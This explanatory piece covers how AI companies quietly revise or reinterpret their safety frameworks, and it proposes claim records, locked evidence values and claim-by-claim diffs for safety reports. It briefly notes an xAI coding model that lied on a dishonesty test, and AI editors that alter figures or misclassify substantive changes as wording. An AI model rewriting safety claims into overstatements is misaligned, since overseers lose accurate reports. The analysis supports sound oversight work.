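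That month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that an older promise had disappeared. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to the article, it had now released a model under ASL-3 protections without doing so. Anthropic replied that in October 2024 it had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete maintained that the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests included in the original promise. The article first implied that Anthropic had not disclosed the change, then added a clarification that a redline linked from the version page discussed it. The page's own summary did not flag the change, and even a reporter looking for it had missed the explanation.

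Some of the changes in OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework were also easy to see. The company announced that it would stop testing models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people, and would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found a less prominent change, which was that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the framework updated. The new framework has an appendix that lists changes, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warns readers not to rely on it because it is incomplete.

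A company can also change what a policy means in practice without editing it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives several examples collected by the Midas Project, which tracks these policies. xAI had ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on one test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without all the safeguards that critics thought its framework required, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Comparing two versions of the policy would reveal neither case, so a reader would have to compare the policy with what the company did.

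Gallagher regards version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as a serious retreat, because it dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more favourable, on the grounds that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. Both could argue from the text because Anthropic had announced the rewrite and published its reasons. No editing procedure can settle a disagreement about substance like this one, but a good procedure can make sure the debate happens before the change takes effect.

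### One sentence and the claims that rest on it

In an invented example, a company's risk report contains the sentence "No success in 50 attempts per task on the March version of the model." An editor, asked to make the report easier to read, changes this to "The model cannot do this task." The new sentence is shorter and clearer, but it omits the number of attempts and the model version, and it turns a test result into a claim about what the model can do.

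If 50 independent attempts all fail, the formula for clean test runs gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 5.8% on the success rate. If the true rate were 1%, the company would still see 50 failures in 50 attempts 61% of the time, but someone who tried 500 times would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

Three other claims in the report cite this sentence.

| Claim | With the original sentence | After the rewrite |
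|---|---|---|
| C-18: A person who keeps trying will fail. | Not supported, since 500 attempts may well succeed | Seems to follow |
| C-23: The company need not watch for repeated attempts. | Not supported, because it relies on C-18 | Seems to follow |
| C-31: The September version cannot do the task either. | Not supported until somebody tests that version | Seems to follow |

An editor who reads in the revised report that the task is impossible may remove the monitoring section as unnecessary. The change in wording would then affect what the company does. The finished report would be consistent, so the error would be as hard to notice as the one in the report about the leaking seal.

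The phrase "per task" also matters. If the company ran 20 tasks, someone might combine the results into "no success in 1,000 attempts", which suggests a success rate below 0.3%. But that bound applies only to the average across tasks. The model could still succeed 5% of the time on one task, and an attacker would choose that one.

A dispute over similar details followed Google's February 2026 update to the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the existing safety evaluations of the earlier model still applied. Google later added that it had carried out further evaluations.

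Test results also depend on how the testers prompted the model. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. It judged that it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. Still, a failure is weaker evidence that a model can't do a task if the testers didn't use those techniques, and readers can't tell whether they did if a summary omits the test conditions.

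### A procedure for changing safety documents

A company could prevent the error in the example by keeping a record for every claim that supports a safety decision. Each record includes an identifier that stays the same however often someone rewrites the sentence stating the claim.

```
Claim C-12    No success in 50 attempts per task
              on the March version of the model
Evidence      E-7: test log, 0 of 50 on each of 20 tasks
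Conditions    March version, standard tools, no fine-tuning
Used by       C-18, C-23, C-31
Approved by   (name and date)
```

Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose similar records for medical devices. Theirs also contain the assumptions behind a claim, any doubts about it, the reviewer's decision with a short reason, and the history of later changes. They have not yet evaluated the idea but plan to in a project called MedSafe.

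The company then locks the numbers and conditions. The software that assembles the report inserts "0 of 50" and "March version" from the record, and a model that edits the prose has no permission to change them. The experiment by Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni showed that instructions alone are not enough. But the lock protects only these values. An editor could keep "0 of 50" and still add an unsupported conclusion, such as "so the model cannot do the task".

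Reviewers need a diff by claim, which sets the old and new versions of each claim side by side and lists any changes to its content.

```
C-12       Old: No success in 50 attempts per task
                on the March version of the model
           New: The model cannot do this task
Attempts   50 per task    ->  missing
Version    March          ->  missing
Strength   not observed   ->  impossible
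Recheck    C-18, C-23, C-31
```

This works even for a full rewrite, where an ordinary diff would mark almost every line. The list should also show each claim that has disappeared and each new claim that lacks evidence. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the list would have included the commitment to pause.

Finally, an editor can approve changes in wording, but the person responsible for the safety decision has to approve changes in substance by name, after somebody has rechecked the claims that depend on them. Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for the whole document. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

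The FDA already distinguishes between edits that only clarify a software requirement and edits that change the specification. Rephrasing a requirement more clearly, without changing what the device does, probably needs no new 510(k). In two of the FDA's examples, a laboratory analyser mixes new records with old ones. In the first, the code departed from a correct requirement, so the manufacturer only has to document the fix. In the second, a badly worded requirement caused the error. Correcting it changes the specification, so the manufacturer has to go on to the FDA's questions about risk.

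The complete procedure is a proposal, and the evidence for its steps is uneven.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Fixed identifiers and links | Engineers have long traced requirements this way; Gangopadhyay and colleagues' records for AI-written items await evaluation. |
| Numbers and conditions locked to evidence | Proposed |
| Diff by claim | A checklist for comparing claims greatly reduced wrong approvals in Kaliutau's test on 80 short passages, but that test did not cover whole safety documents. |
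| Separate approval for wording and substance | The FDA and Anthropic draw this distinction, but without a measured error rate. |

The records take work to set up, and they protect only the claims they cover. A company could start with the claims that, if wrong, would change a decision such as whether to release a model or remove a safeguard. The records also make deliberate tampering easier to notice, as long as the people who edit the text cannot also edit the evidence.

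Sorting changes into wording or substance is the weakest step. Suppose an AI rewrite alters 400 claims, and a model classes 380 of the changes as wording, two of them wrongly. If the responsible person checks a random 50 of the 380, the chance of finding at least one of the two errors is only about 25%. It would be safer to use fixed rules that treat any change to a number, a condition, a negation or a word such as "may", "all" or "cannot" as substance until a person decides otherwise. These rules would send many harmless edits to the approver, but fewer if the agent left sound sentences alone.
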